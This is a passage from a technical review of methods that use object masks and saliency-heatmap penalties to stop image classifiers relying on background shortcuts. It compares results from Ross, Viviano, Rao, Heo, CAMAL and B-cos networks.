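The penalty shrinks gradients in irrelevant places but does not enlarge them in relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose this because gradients are often small even at relevant inputs when a picture is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They explicitly assume that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining the explanations should change the behaviour too.

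Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. If $\lambda_1$ is far too high, the network does no better than guessing. The usual way to choose such a setting is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out validation pictures, but that can fail here because those pictures often contain the same shortcut.

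Their main image test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the square's shade was $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so the shade alone identified the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in the test, while the same design reached 96% on digits without squares. Penalising the gradient on the squares raised test accuracy to about 96%. This is good evidence that the network relied less on the squares, because otherwise it would have made many mistakes. But the annotation marked the shortcut itself, so someone had to find the shortcut first.

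*Right for Better Reasons* (2021) objects that input gradients only approximate the decision boundary. This could matter for the grey squares, whose training shades are 25 steps apart. A network's output could be flat at each of the ten shades and change steeply between them. The gradient on the squares would then be zero in every training picture, even though the network relied on them completely. The recovered test accuracy shows that this did not happen here.

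### Two ways to satisfy the penalty without changing reliance

In the earlier four-cell example, Grad-CAM put 80% of its heat on an object that added nothing to the score. Suppose training rewards a higher in-mask share. Training can raise each of the object's two activations from 4 to 19 without changing the weights. The average weight is still 2, so Grad-CAM gives each object cell 38 and each background cell 2, and the in-mask share rises to 76/80, or 95%. The score is still 8 and comes entirely from the background, because the network multiplies the object's activations by 0.

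This change leaves the score the same, so the classification loss does not penalise it. With a single feature map, the in-mask share also gives no gradient to the weights, which determine what the network uses, because the average weight multiplies every cell equally and cancels out of the share. If there were many feature maps, the penalty would also favour those that are active on the object, which could change what the network relies on.

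The model can also carry information about the background into the object's positions. Cells in late layers have large receptive fields, so a cell at a boat's position can respond to the water around it. Suppose the two object cells have an activation of 4 whenever the picture contains water, the background cells have 0, and all the weights are 1. The score is again 8, and all the heat is on the object.

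| | Original | Larger activations on the object | Background information moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (object, background) | 4, 1 | 19, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Weights (object, background) | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Score | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Grad-CAM in-mask share | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| HiResCAM in-mask share | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Score with the object blanked | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Score with the background blanked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

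Using HiResCAM in the penalty would block the first route but not the second. Global average pooling also blocks the first route at the last convolutional layer, because every cell of a feature map then has the same weight. These examples prove that a network can satisfy a heatmap penalty while relying on the background as much as before, but they do not show how often training leads to such a network.

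### Six kinds of training on X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) looked at real networks in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They started from the common assumption that a model which does well on new data has heatmaps in the right places, and expected mask feedback to improve both together. They trained a ResNet-18 in six ways:

- ordinary training, without masks;
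- the penalty of Ross and colleagues;
- GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask;
- Masked, which trains on pictures whose pixels outside the mask are in random order, and tests on intact pictures;
- ActDiff, which shows the network each picture and a copy with a shuffled background, and penalises the distance between its internal responses to the two;
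- Adversarial, which trains a second network to tell those responses apart and the classifier to prevent this.

Only GradMask and the Ross penalty act on a heatmap. The other three methods that use masks change the picture instead.

To measure overlap, Viviano and colleagues made heatmaps with the input gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion. From each heatmap they took the hottest pixels, as many as the mask contained, and computed their intersection over union (IoU) with the mask. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and always scoring the negative image higher gives 0.

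In the first, artificial task, the network had to tell pictures with one cross from pictures with two. A box in a bottom corner gave away the answer in the training pictures, but it was in the opposite corner in the validation and test pictures. Networks trained the ordinary way learned to use the box and got an AUC of 0. Those trained with Masked, ActDiff or Adversarial learned to count the crosses. The two gradient penalties stopped networks from following the box, but training was unstable and the networks never reached the best performance. Across all the runs, higher IoU went with higher AUC. Masked was a partial exception, because its networks did well even though their heatmaps still highlighted the box.

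In the second task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from a Spanish collection of X-rays and 10% from an American one, and in the test the proportions were reversed. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the picture, where the two collections visibly differ. The third task was to detect pneumonia, with boxes around the affected areas as masks. The shortcut was the direction in which the X-rays passed through the patient, either front to back or back to front. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases were X-rayed in one direction, and in the test 90% were X-rayed in the other.

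The table gives averages over ten runs, with IoU for the input gradient.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, IoU | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

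The IoU figures are not comparable between the tasks, because the masks differ in size. Hot pixels scattered at random would give an IoU of 0.33 with a mask that covers half the picture and 0.05 with one that covers a tenth.

On the heart task, GradMask and ActDiff improved both AUC and IoU, as Viviano and colleagues had expected. But Masked had the highest AUC with almost no change in IoU. The mismatch was larger for pneumonia. ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while its IoU fell slightly with all three attribution methods. GradMask had the highest IoU with the input gradient, but its AUC was no better than guessing. The individual X-ray runs did not show the relationship between IoU and AUC that appeared in the artificial task.

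GradMask's AUC of 0.49 is still a large change from 0.20. An AUC of 0.20 is so far below 0.5 that the network must be systematically wrong, presumably because it relies on the view. GradMask seems to have weakened that reliance without teaching the network to recognise pneumonia.

Without the artificial link between view and disease, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.76 on pneumonia. The AUC was 0.60 with ActDiff and 0.75 with either GradMask or the Ross penalty.

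### Why overlap and accuracy came apart

Unfaithful gradient heatmaps could explain some of the mismatch but not all of it, because ActDiff's IoU on pneumonia was also low (0.04) with occlusion, which measures the effect of actually changing the picture. Occlusion has a weakness here too, because it covered parts of the X-ray in black, while ActDiff trained the network to ignore shuffled pixels. A network can ignore shuffled pixels and still react to a black square, which was not in its training images.

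None of these methods removes shortcuts that may also exist inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues add that a network can learn a filter from the area inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it. This would put heat outside the mask even if the network had learned nothing from that area.

Finally, the shortcut may have no particular location. In the average X-rays for the two views, the lungs, shoulders and torso all differ, so a network could probably predict the view from the inside of a pneumonia box. Neither a mask nor a perfectly faithful heatmap could then separate the shortcut from the disease. With GradMask, more of the heat was in the boxes, but the network still could not recognise pneumonia. This result fits both this explanation and the previous one, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

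Differences in learning rate further complicate Viviano and colleagues' results. In a second search for ActDiff settings on the pneumonia task, they allowed much weaker penalties. The search selected a weight of about $9 \times 10^{-13}$, and AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. A penalty that weak can hardly influence training, although they suggest that even tiny weights have a strong effect here. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is a more likely cause of the improvement. It was about 0.00002 in this run and 0.00004 in the main ActDiff runs, compared with 0.01 for ordinary training. The rise in AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 is therefore weak evidence that the mask helped, but it is still good evidence that AUC can change a great deal while overlap with the mask hardly changes.

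Viviano and colleagues also chose the settings on validation pictures where the link between view and disease was already reversed. When the validation pictures had the same link as the training pictures, and each penalty had a weight of 1, ActDiff's AUC on the pneumonia test was 0.33 and GradMask's was 0.37, the same as for ordinary training. GradMask kept its advantage on the heart task, with 0.74 against 0.64. They recommend taking validation pictures from a different environment, which does not require knowing what the shortcut is.

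The poor results for the Ross penalty are partly due to tuning as well. On both X-ray tasks the search chose 0.0001, the lowest weight it was allowed to try. But a weight of 1 did not help either. One possible reason is that the penalty adds up the log-probabilities of the classes. For two classes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ and scores $S_1$ and $S_0$,

$$\nabla\big(\log p + \log(1-p)\big) = (1-2p)\,\nabla(S_1 - S_0)$$

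which is zero when $p$ is one half. The penalty therefore hardly acts on pictures about which the network is undecided. GradMask penalises $\nabla(S_1 - S_0)$ itself and does not have this problem.

### Which penalty, and how good the masks must be

Rao and colleagues compared four penalties on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO, with boxes in place of masks.

| Penalty | Effect inside the box | Effect outside the box |
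|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ distance between heatmap and box | Pushes heat towards the same high value everywhere | Suppresses heat |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | Pushes heat towards the same high value everywhere | None |
| Ross penalty, extended to any attribution method | None | Suppresses heat |
| Energy, the negative of the in-mask share | Rewards heat anywhere in the box | Suppresses heat |

They applied these penalties to ordinary ResNet-50s and to two variants. One variant reduces the compute needed for integrated gradients enough to use them in training. The other, B-cos, is designed so that each class score can be written as an exact sum of contributions from the pixels.

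The Energy penalty gave the best in-mask share for a given classification performance, and the $L_1$ penalty gave the best IoU in nearly all cases. Each penalty did best on the measure it most resembles, so how the penalties rank depends partly on the overlap measure used.

The Energy penalty was also much less sensitive than $L_1$ to inaccurate boxes. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%, the Energy results hardly changed, while the $L_1$ results became markedly worse, as the formulas would lead one to expect, because $L_1$ pushes the network to fill the whole box with heat, including any background in it. Boxes on 25 pictures, 1% of the PASCAL training set, raised the in-mask share by up to 23 percentage points and lowered the classification F1 score by 0.3 points.

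A higher in-mask share usually came with somewhat lower classification performance, although some guided networks improved on both. Rao and colleagues explain that the test pictures contain the same helpful context as the training pictures, so a network that ignores the context loses useful evidence. If so, the drop is a sign that guidance changed what the network relies on. But a penalty can also lower performance just by interfering with training.

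Another of their results is relevant to the second route in the four-cell example. They applied the penalty to heatmaps from later layers of B-cos networks, then measured the in-mask share of the pixel heatmaps. This share rose by about as much as when they penalised the pixel heatmaps directly. If the networks had merely moved background information into the object's positions, the share should not have risen this much. However, even in a B-cos network, each pixel's coefficient depends on the whole picture, so this result does not rule out an influence from the background.

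### Heatmaps trained into segmentations

A network can learn to produce heatmaps that overlap a mask, just as it learns to produce class labels. In *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2024) show that the simplest form of layer-wise relevance propagation has the structure of the second half of a segmentation network, using the classifier's weights. They then apply an ordinary segmentation loss to the heatmaps during training, alongside the usual classification loss.

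With a ResNet-50 and all 1,464 segmented training pictures of PASCAL VOC 2012, the heatmaps reached a mean IoU of 61.5%. A U-Net, a standard segmentation network, reached 60.1% with the same ResNet-50 as its first half. With only 20 segmented pictures, the heatmaps reached 39.8% and the U-Net 25.9%. The classifier's F1 score was 81.6% before this training and 81.5% after.

Yu and colleagues conclude that a classifier can concentrate all its relevance on the object without losing performance. They contrast this with the trade-off that Rao and colleagues found, and suggest that their own two losses mostly push the class score in the same direction. The network may have stopped using the background, or the background may still affect the score in ways the heatmap does not show. Accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because the usual backgrounds are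 still there. Either way, after such training, a heatmap that traces the object is not evidence of what the network relies on, since the network was trained to produce it.

If training changes what a network uses, heatmaps from other attribution methods should change too. Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*, with networks that detect damaged bottles. They trained the networks to make the average of the last convolutional layer's feature maps match masks of the damage. This average serves as a heatmap, but it contains no gradients or weights, so it shows where the network is active but not whether that activity affects the score.

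They measured how well the heatmaps separated damaged from undamaged pixels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For one network, EfficientNetB0, the trained heatmap improved from 0.531 to 0.627 when the training data included synthetic pictures. Grad-CAM on the same networks rose from 0.752 to 0.772, but the change was not statistically significant. Only ResNet50 improved significantly on both kinds of heatmap. Classification did not change significantly for any network. These results give little sign that the training changed much beyond the heatmap it targeted, but each run held out only about ten damaged bottles, so the study could easily have missed modest effects.

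In *CanopyFormer*, Fernando, Ginige and colleagues (2026) train a network to mark forest in aerial photographs, with a penalty that trains its attention to match the forest mask. Attention measures how strongly each patch of the picture influences the others inside the network. The share of the forest covered by high attention rose from 3% to 75%, while segmentation quality fell slightly.

They then removed the quarter of the patches with the most attention, and the network's total forest score fell by 12.1%, compared with 33.0% when they removed random patches. As a control, they also removed patches in order of forest content, because attention trained to follow the forest could do well on a removal test just by highlighting forest. For the trained network, removing the most-attended patches had the smallest effect of the three. Fernando and colleagues conclude that the training improved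 alignment with the mask but not faithfulness. They tested a segmentation network, and a classifier might behave differently.

### CAMAL

The method CAMAL, which Hundal and colleagues published in May 2026, reports improvements in both overlap and faithfulness. It scales each Grad-CAM heatmap to values between 0 and 1 and computes the average heat inside the mask, $\alpha$, and outside it, $\beta$. The loss for one picture is

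$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda(\beta - \alpha)$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The penalty is lowest when the heat is at its maximum everywhere on the object and zero elsewhere. If a network recognises dogs by their heads, an accurate heatmap therefore gets a worse value than one that covers the whole dog. Hundal and colleagues intend this, because they think a reliable decision should draw on the entire object. Rao and colleagues prefer to let the network choose which evidence to use inside the box.

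Hundal and colleagues trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-T and EfficientNet-B0), two transformers (ViT-B/16 and SwinV2-T) and one hybrid (MaxViT-T). The images were breast ultrasound scans, 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and 102 kinds of flowers. They compared CAMAL with ordinary training and with a baseline guided by regions from CLIP instead of masks. The table gives the range of mean IoU across the six networks.

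| Training | Ultrasound | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMAL | 34–44% | 67–80% | 69–81% |
| CLIP regions | 1.8–2.8% | 2.5–5.1% | 5.3–12.5% |
| No guidance | 2.0–14.4% | 3.7–10.8% | 1.8–9.7% |

Despite this large difference in IoU, CAMAL and the CLIP baseline were about equally accurate. CAMAL's average accuracy was higher in 9 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, lower in 8, and tied in one. On pets, for example, SwinV2-T reached 90.6% with CAMAL and 91.5% with CLIP regions.

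One reason may be that IoU exaggerates the difference. Hundal and colleagues count a pixel as hot only if its value is above 0.7, and a small hot region has a low IoU even if all of it lies on the object. However, their example pictures show CLIP-guided networks highlighting the background. In-mask share would have distinguished small hot regions on the object from hot regions on the background.

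Another possible reason is that the heatmaps changed much more than the networks' reliance did. Reliance may also have changed without affecting accuracy, because the test pictures come from the same collections as the training pictures and have the same kinds of background. Accuracy on such pictures cannot show which of these explanations is true.

The evidence that CAMAL's heatmaps are faithful comes from a removal test. CAMAL had a 39% lower area under the deletion curve than the CLIP baseline and a 35.3% higher area under the insertion curve, and both results favour CAMAL. The differences from ordinary training were much smaller, at 13.6% and 6.4%.

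These results may largely reflect how much of the object the heatmap covers. CAMAL's heatmaps cover most of the object, so removing the hottest pixels removes the object, and almost any classifier then becomes less confident. When an ordinary network's heatmap has only a small hot region, the test removes that region first and then pixels whose ranking may mean little. The network's confidence can therefore fall more slowly even if it relies on the object just as much.

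Two controls would help separate reliance from coverage. The first is to remove pixels in a random order, and then in the order given by the mask. If the mask's order lowers confidence as much as the heatmap's, the heatmap adds no information beyond the object's outline. The second is to remove the same masked region from the inputs to the CAMAL network and the ordinary one, to compare their reliance on it directly. The appendix to CAMAL reports neither control, and each of its removal tests used one picture per class, or three ultrasound scans per training run.

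### Accuracy gains over unguided training

The strongest argument for heatmap penalties is that guided networks are often more accurate, so someone who only wants a better classifier has good reason to try them. CAMAL had a higher average accuracy than ordinary training in 16 of 18 combinations. ConvNeXt-T improved from 71.9% to 83.8% on ultrasound scans, and ResNet-18 improved from 73.9% to 78.2% on pets. Guidance lengthens training by up to 73% but adds no computation once the network is in use.

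Whether these gains come from using the right part of the image is less clear. The largest ones occurred where ordinary training had done unusually badly, while MaxViT-T, the best network on ultrasound, gained only 0.6 points. A penalty can also help by making training more stable or discouraging memorisation. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, each pixel's brightness often worked better as a training mask than a real segmentation did, and the CLIP baseline matched CAMAL's accuracy with much poorer regions. Training with masks from other images would show how much of the gain depends on having the correct masks.

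Tests in which the shortcut fails are more informative, and Rao and colleagues ran one with pictures of birds. In training, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land, so the bird and the background predicted the label equally well. The test included waterbirds on land. An unguided B-cos network correctly labelled 43.4% of these pictures as waterbirds and labelled the other 56.6% as landbirds, in line with the background.

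With the Energy penalty and boxes on 1% of the training pictures, the network followed the bird in 56.1% of the pictures where bird and background disagreed. When Rao and colleagues reversed the mask, so that the penalty favoured heat outside the box, the network followed the background in 62.8%. General benefits of a penalty, such as more stable training, cannot easily explain why reliance moved in whichever direction the mask indicated. The effect was modest, though, since the network guided towards the bird still followed the background in 44% of these pictures.

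## Ways of giving mask feedback that depend less on the heatmap

A mask can guide training without a heatmap. If the mask marks the pixels that should not matter, a trainer can change those pixels and require the same answer. ActDiff and the training on shuffled backgrounds both did this with X-rays. Other researchers show people a heatmap but repair the model with edited pictures. Still others build networks that compute their scores from the heatmap itself.

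### Changing the pixels that should not matter

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, train a network to withstand the worst change to the irrelevant pixels. Their mask $m$ is 1 at those pixels and 0 elsewhere. With $\ell$ for the classification loss, they minimise

$$\sum_n \left[\, \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n), y_n\big) \right]$$

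Here $\epsilon$ changes each pixel by at most $\kappa$, and multiplying by $m_n$ confines the change to irrelevant pixels. $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term, which is small only if the network still gives the right label after the most damaging change. The two ways of evading a heatmap penalty in the earlier four-cell example would not work here, because in both cases blanking the background still took the score from 8 to 0.

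Nobody can compute the worst change exactly for a large network. Heo and colleagues either search for it with gradient steps, which may miss it, or use interval bounds. The bounds give a range that is certain to contain the output, but the range becomes too wide in large networks. The option that needs the least computation is to average the loss over random noise.

The earlier worry about the grey squares applies to gradient penalties in general. A network's output could be flat at every training value but change between them. Suppose an irrelevant pixel has brightness $b = 0$ in every picture of one class and $b = 1$ in every picture of the other, and the output is $3b^2 - 2b^3$. The output depends only on this pixel and rises from 0 to 1 as the pixel brightens. But its slope, $6b - 6b^2$, is zero at both training values, so the penalty is zero too.

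Heo and colleagues prove a general result for Gaussian processes, a family of random functions that statisticians fit to data. Even if the slope along an irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, moving along that feature can still change the output. The change becomes small only if the functions are very smooth. They illustrate this with coloured points in a plane, where only the horizontal position should matter. A small network with a gradient penalty learned a boundary that was nearly vertical at the training points but curved overall. A strong penalty on the network's weights straightened the boundary, but such smoothing can remove detail that the network needs. Training with interval bounds gave nearly vertical boundaries without any smoothing.

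For training with perturbations, they prove an upper limit on how much the output can change:

$$|f(x+\delta) - f(x)| \le 2\,C\,r\,\delta_{\max}\, f_{\max}$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the irrelevant feature alone, $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest such change, $f_{\max}$ is the largest output, and $r$ measures how rough the functions are. $C$ measures how thoroughly training covered the possible values of the irrelevant feature. It is the greatest distance, along that feature, from any input to the nearest input with a low loss. Better training makes $C$ smaller, so the limit can tighten without smoothing the whole function.

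Coverage depends on the size of the changes. In the example with brightness $b$, raising $b$ from 0 to 0.1 changes the output by only 0.028, so a network trained with $\kappa = 0.1$ could keep most of its reliance on the pixel. Backgrounds have a similar problem, because adding a little noise to water gives noisy water rather than land.

### When much of the picture is irrelevant

Perturbations work less well when many features are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues consider a linear model that predicts a number $y$ from $D$ irrelevant features, each exactly equal to $y$, and one relevant feature, equal to $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. After training with random noise on the irrelevant features, each of them has a weight of $1/(D+K)$ and the relevant feature has a weight of $K/(D+K)$. With $K = 10$, the relevant feature gets half the total weight if there are 10 irrelevant features, but only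 1% if there are 990. Independent noise averages out over many features, so the model can rely on the irrelevant features together with little error.

This proof covers only random noise. For a linear model, the worst change pushes all the irrelevant features so that their effects add up, and averaging doesn't protect against that. In a deep network, however, the worst change is hard to find, and the experiments suggest that this difficulty matters.

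Heo and colleagues tested their method on a version of Decoy-MNIST in which half of each picture is a handwritten digit and the other half is a simple decoy that indicates the label in training but not in the test. They also used photographs of healthy and diseased plant leaves, where the background is the shortcut. Their third dataset was skin lesions from the ISIC collection, where half of the benign lesions have a colourful patch beside them. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group of pictures that the network classifies least accurately. The groups are the ten digits, the two plant labels, and three kinds of skin picture: benign with a patch, benign without one, and cancerous.

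| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Perturbation, found by gradient steps | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

On Decoy-MNIST, the network misclassified about half the pictures of the hardest digit when trained with either method alone, but almost solved the task when trained with both. So heatmap penalties are useful, even though a network can in principle evade them. Heo and colleagues write that combining the methods beat either alone on every dataset, but on the plants this particular combination did slightly worse than perturbation alone. The combination did help there when it used interval bounds instead of gradient steps, raising worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 80.1%.

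The gradients in the Decoy-MNIST networks suggest why the two methods complement each other. With the gradient penalty, the median gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit, because the penalty had made the network insensitive to both. With interval bounds, the gradient on the decoy was only a twentieth of that on the digit, but its absolute size was 6.7. This perturbation method had made the network use the digit but had not fully removed the decoy's influence.

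On the skin-lesion data, the gradient penalty and the combination also missed more cancers than ordinary training did, which worst-group accuracy does not show. Ordinary training correctly labelled 79.6% of the cancers, the gradient penalty 63.2%, and the combination 70.4%. The ordinary network probably labelled some cancers correctly because they had no patch beside them. A network that ignores the patch needs better evidence from the lesion itself, which a mask does not supply.

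### Penalising the gradient around each picture

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it throughout a neighbourhood of each training picture. They replace the gradient at the picture with the largest gradient nearby:

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| < \varepsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|$$

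In the brightness example, the ordinary penalty uses the slope at $b = 0$, which is 0. Within a distance of 0.1 the slope reaches 0.54, so the new penalty is large, even though the output has changed by only 0.028. If the gradient on the masked pixels stays below $\delta$ throughout the neighbourhood, moving those pixels a distance $d$ within it can change the output by at most $\delta d$. The penalty therefore directly limits reliance on the masked pixels, at least for changes within the neighbourhood.

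As with perturbations, the maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so Ghitu and colleagues estimate it by random sampling, gradient steps or interval bounds. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of the interval version with that of earlier methods.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 64.8% | 63.0% |
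| Interval perturbation and gradient penalty | 88.1% | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| Largest nearby gradient, interval version | 94.7% | 82.3% | 71.5% |

Random sampling did even better on skin lesions, at 78.2%, but it reached only 66.5% on the plants, where its results varied widely between runs. The ordinary gradient penalty scores much higher on Decoy-MNIST here than in Heo and colleagues' experiments, probably because their version fills half the picture with the decoy. The figures in the two tables are therefore not comparable.

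Masks are expensive, so the number a method needs matters. On Decoy-MNIST, Ghitu and colleagues found that the interval version's performance barely dropped as they reduced the share of training pictures with masks, until no masks were left. The ordinary gradient penalty and perturbation with interval bounds both got worse quickly.

### Measuring reliance with noise

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires test pictures in which the shortcut fails, and many datasets have none. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, use masks and ordinary photographs to measure how much a network relies on the object and how much on its surroundings. They add noise outside the mask and call the resulting accuracy core accuracy, since only the object, or core, remains intact. Adding noise inside the mask instead gives spurious accuracy. A network that relies on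 the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

The gap between the two also depends on how well a network tolerates noise in general. Relative core sensitivity corrects for this by dividing the gap by the largest gap possible at the same average accuracy:

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{a_{\text{core}} - a_{\text{spurious}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{a_{\text{core}} + a_{\text{spurious}}}{2}$$

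Suppose one network scores 95% and 90%, and another scores 55% and 50%. Both gaps are 5 points. The first network's average is 92.5%, so its gap could be at most 15 points, and its RCS is 5/15, or 0.33. The second network's average is 52.5%, so its gap could be at most 95 points, and its RCS is 5/95, or 0.05.

Singla and colleagues tested 42 networks trained by others. Convolutional networks had an average RCS of 0.41 and transformers 0.23, which suggests that transformers relied more on the surroundings. Two of the networks differed by only 0.4 points in ordinary accuracy but by 9.2 points in core accuracy.

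RCS doesn't need a heatmap of the network being tested, but its masks come from heatmaps of another network. Singla and colleagues took the five most predictive units for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and asked crowd workers whether each unit responded to the object or to something else. The workers judged that 4,370 of the 5,000 units responded to the object, and the maps of where those units were active became the masks. These maps often missed parts of the object, so Singla and colleagues enlarged them for testing.

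Noise can also lower accuracy because it makes the picture unfamiliar, as in the removal tests. RCS corrects for a network's general tolerance of noise but not for the area the noise covers. If the object is small, the noise outside it covers far more pixels than the noise on it.

Another problem is that training sometimes uses the same kind of change as the test. Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with noise outside the mask, with a gradient penalty, or with both. Noise raised core accuracy from 52.0% to 59.2%, the penalty to 54.4%, and the combination to 63.9%, with accuracy on clean pictures slightly above that of ordinary training. Some of the gain from noise may have come only from the network getting used to noisy backgrounds. The same doubt applies to the perturbation methods. On six classes from this collection, Heo and colleagues report an RCS of 0.48 for ordinary training,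 0.53 for the gradient penalty, 0.59 for perturbation and 0.65 for both. A test that replaced the backgrounds with those of other photographs would be more convincing.

### Corrections from people

All these methods need a mask of the shortcut or of everything irrelevant before training starts. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, instead let a person find the fault while the model is learning. Their method, CAIPI, repeats these steps:

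1. The system picks an unlabelled example, usually one about which the model is unsure.
2. It shows a person the model's prediction and an explanation from LIME.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks that part.
4. The system makes copies of the example with the marked part randomised or replaced, keeps the label, and trains the model again with these copies.

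If the heatmap for a horse highlights a copyright tag, the system would add pictures of the same horse with other content in place of the tag, all labelled "horse". Training on these pictures corrects the model's predictions rather than its heatmap. If the heatmap is unfaithful and the model was not using the tag, the added pictures would do little harm, since they would only teach the model to ignore the tag.

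The more serious error is a heatmap that leaves out the tag. People can mark only the parts the explanation shows as relevant, so if LIME never highlights the tag, nobody corrects the model's reliance on it. Blurred backgrounds, which the heatmaps of Adebayo and colleagues mostly failed to reveal, would probably go uncorrected for the same reason. The loop may also never show a person a picture with the tag.

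In their main image experiment, Teso and Kersting put squares like those used by Ross and colleagues on pictures of clothing. They then added copies of every training picture with the square randomised, as if a person had already corrected each one. Accuracy was 48% without the copies and 82% with one copy per picture. With more copies, it passed the 85% achieved with the gradient penalty. This is good evidence that edited examples can remove a known shortcut, but the experiment doesn't test whether people can use heatmaps to find one. In their other experiments, simulated users marked every irrelevant part that the explanation highlighted, which real users might not do.

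In one of those experiments, the model classified small coloured pictures in which two rules always agreed, so the labels could not show which rule was intended. Corrections steered one kind of linear classifier towards whichever rule the simulated user had in mind. They had little effect on another kind, which tends to spread its weight over many features and continued to use both rules. The learner therefore has to be able to stop using a cue when the examples contradict it.

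People may also trust the explanations too readily. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same sequence of predictions three times. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the system had learned the correct rule. The share rose to 65% when the explanations came to highlight the correct pixels, and fell to 12% when they did not. Only the explanations differed, so an unfaithful heatmap that looked right would presumably have been just as persuasive.

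*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) needs no human feedback. It trains a classifier, hides the parts of each training picture that a relative of Grad-CAM highlights most strongly, and then briefly trains the classifier on the masked pictures to push it to find other evidence. Although the method edits the input, it still uses the heatmap to choose which pixels to hide. It also can't distinguish a shortcut from the object, so if the network relies on a boat's hull and the heatmap is faithful, the method hides the hull.

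### B-cos networks

If a network calculated its score from the heatmap, the heatmap could not be unrelated to the score. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, 2022) introduced one such design, and Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, extended it to more kinds of network. An ordinary unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. A B-cos unit scales its weights $\hat w$ to length 1 and also multiplies the sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between weights and input:

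$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat w^{T} x \cdot \big|\cos(x, \hat w)\big|^{B-1}$$

With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary linear unit. With $B = 2$, a cosine of 0.5 halves the output. The output is largest when the weights point in the same direction as the input, so training for high class scores makes the weights resemble patterns in the pictures.

For any one picture, the cosines are fixed, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. The product of these matrices is a single matrix $W(x)$, and the network's output is exactly $W(x)\,x$. Each pixel's contribution to a class score is its value times its entry in that class's row of $W(x)$. The contributions add up to the score because Böhle and colleagues leave out the constant terms that ordinary layers add. In transformers they don't add up to the full score, because transformers add information about each patch's position, and the part of the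 score that comes from this information does not appear in the map.

The design also stops black pixels from disappearing by giving each pixel six values: red, green, blue, and 1 minus each of them. Black is therefore no longer all zeros.

*B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies B-cos to graphs (data made of linked points), notes that ReLU networks can be rewritten as an exact sum in a similar way, but their weights do not generally match the input as B-cos weights do. B-cos mainly adds a map that people can read, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

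The exact sum leaves something out, as a single B-cos unit with $B = 2$ shows. Suppose the unit receives one boat pixel and one water pixel, with a weight of 1 on the boat and 0 on the water.

| Boat, water | Output | Boat's contribution | Water's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

In every row, the contributions add up to the output and all the heat is on the boat. But the water changes the output from 1 to 0.32 by changing the angle between the input and the weights. With a mask of the boat, the in-mask share would be 1 in each case, so a heatmap penalty would not correct the water's effect on the output.

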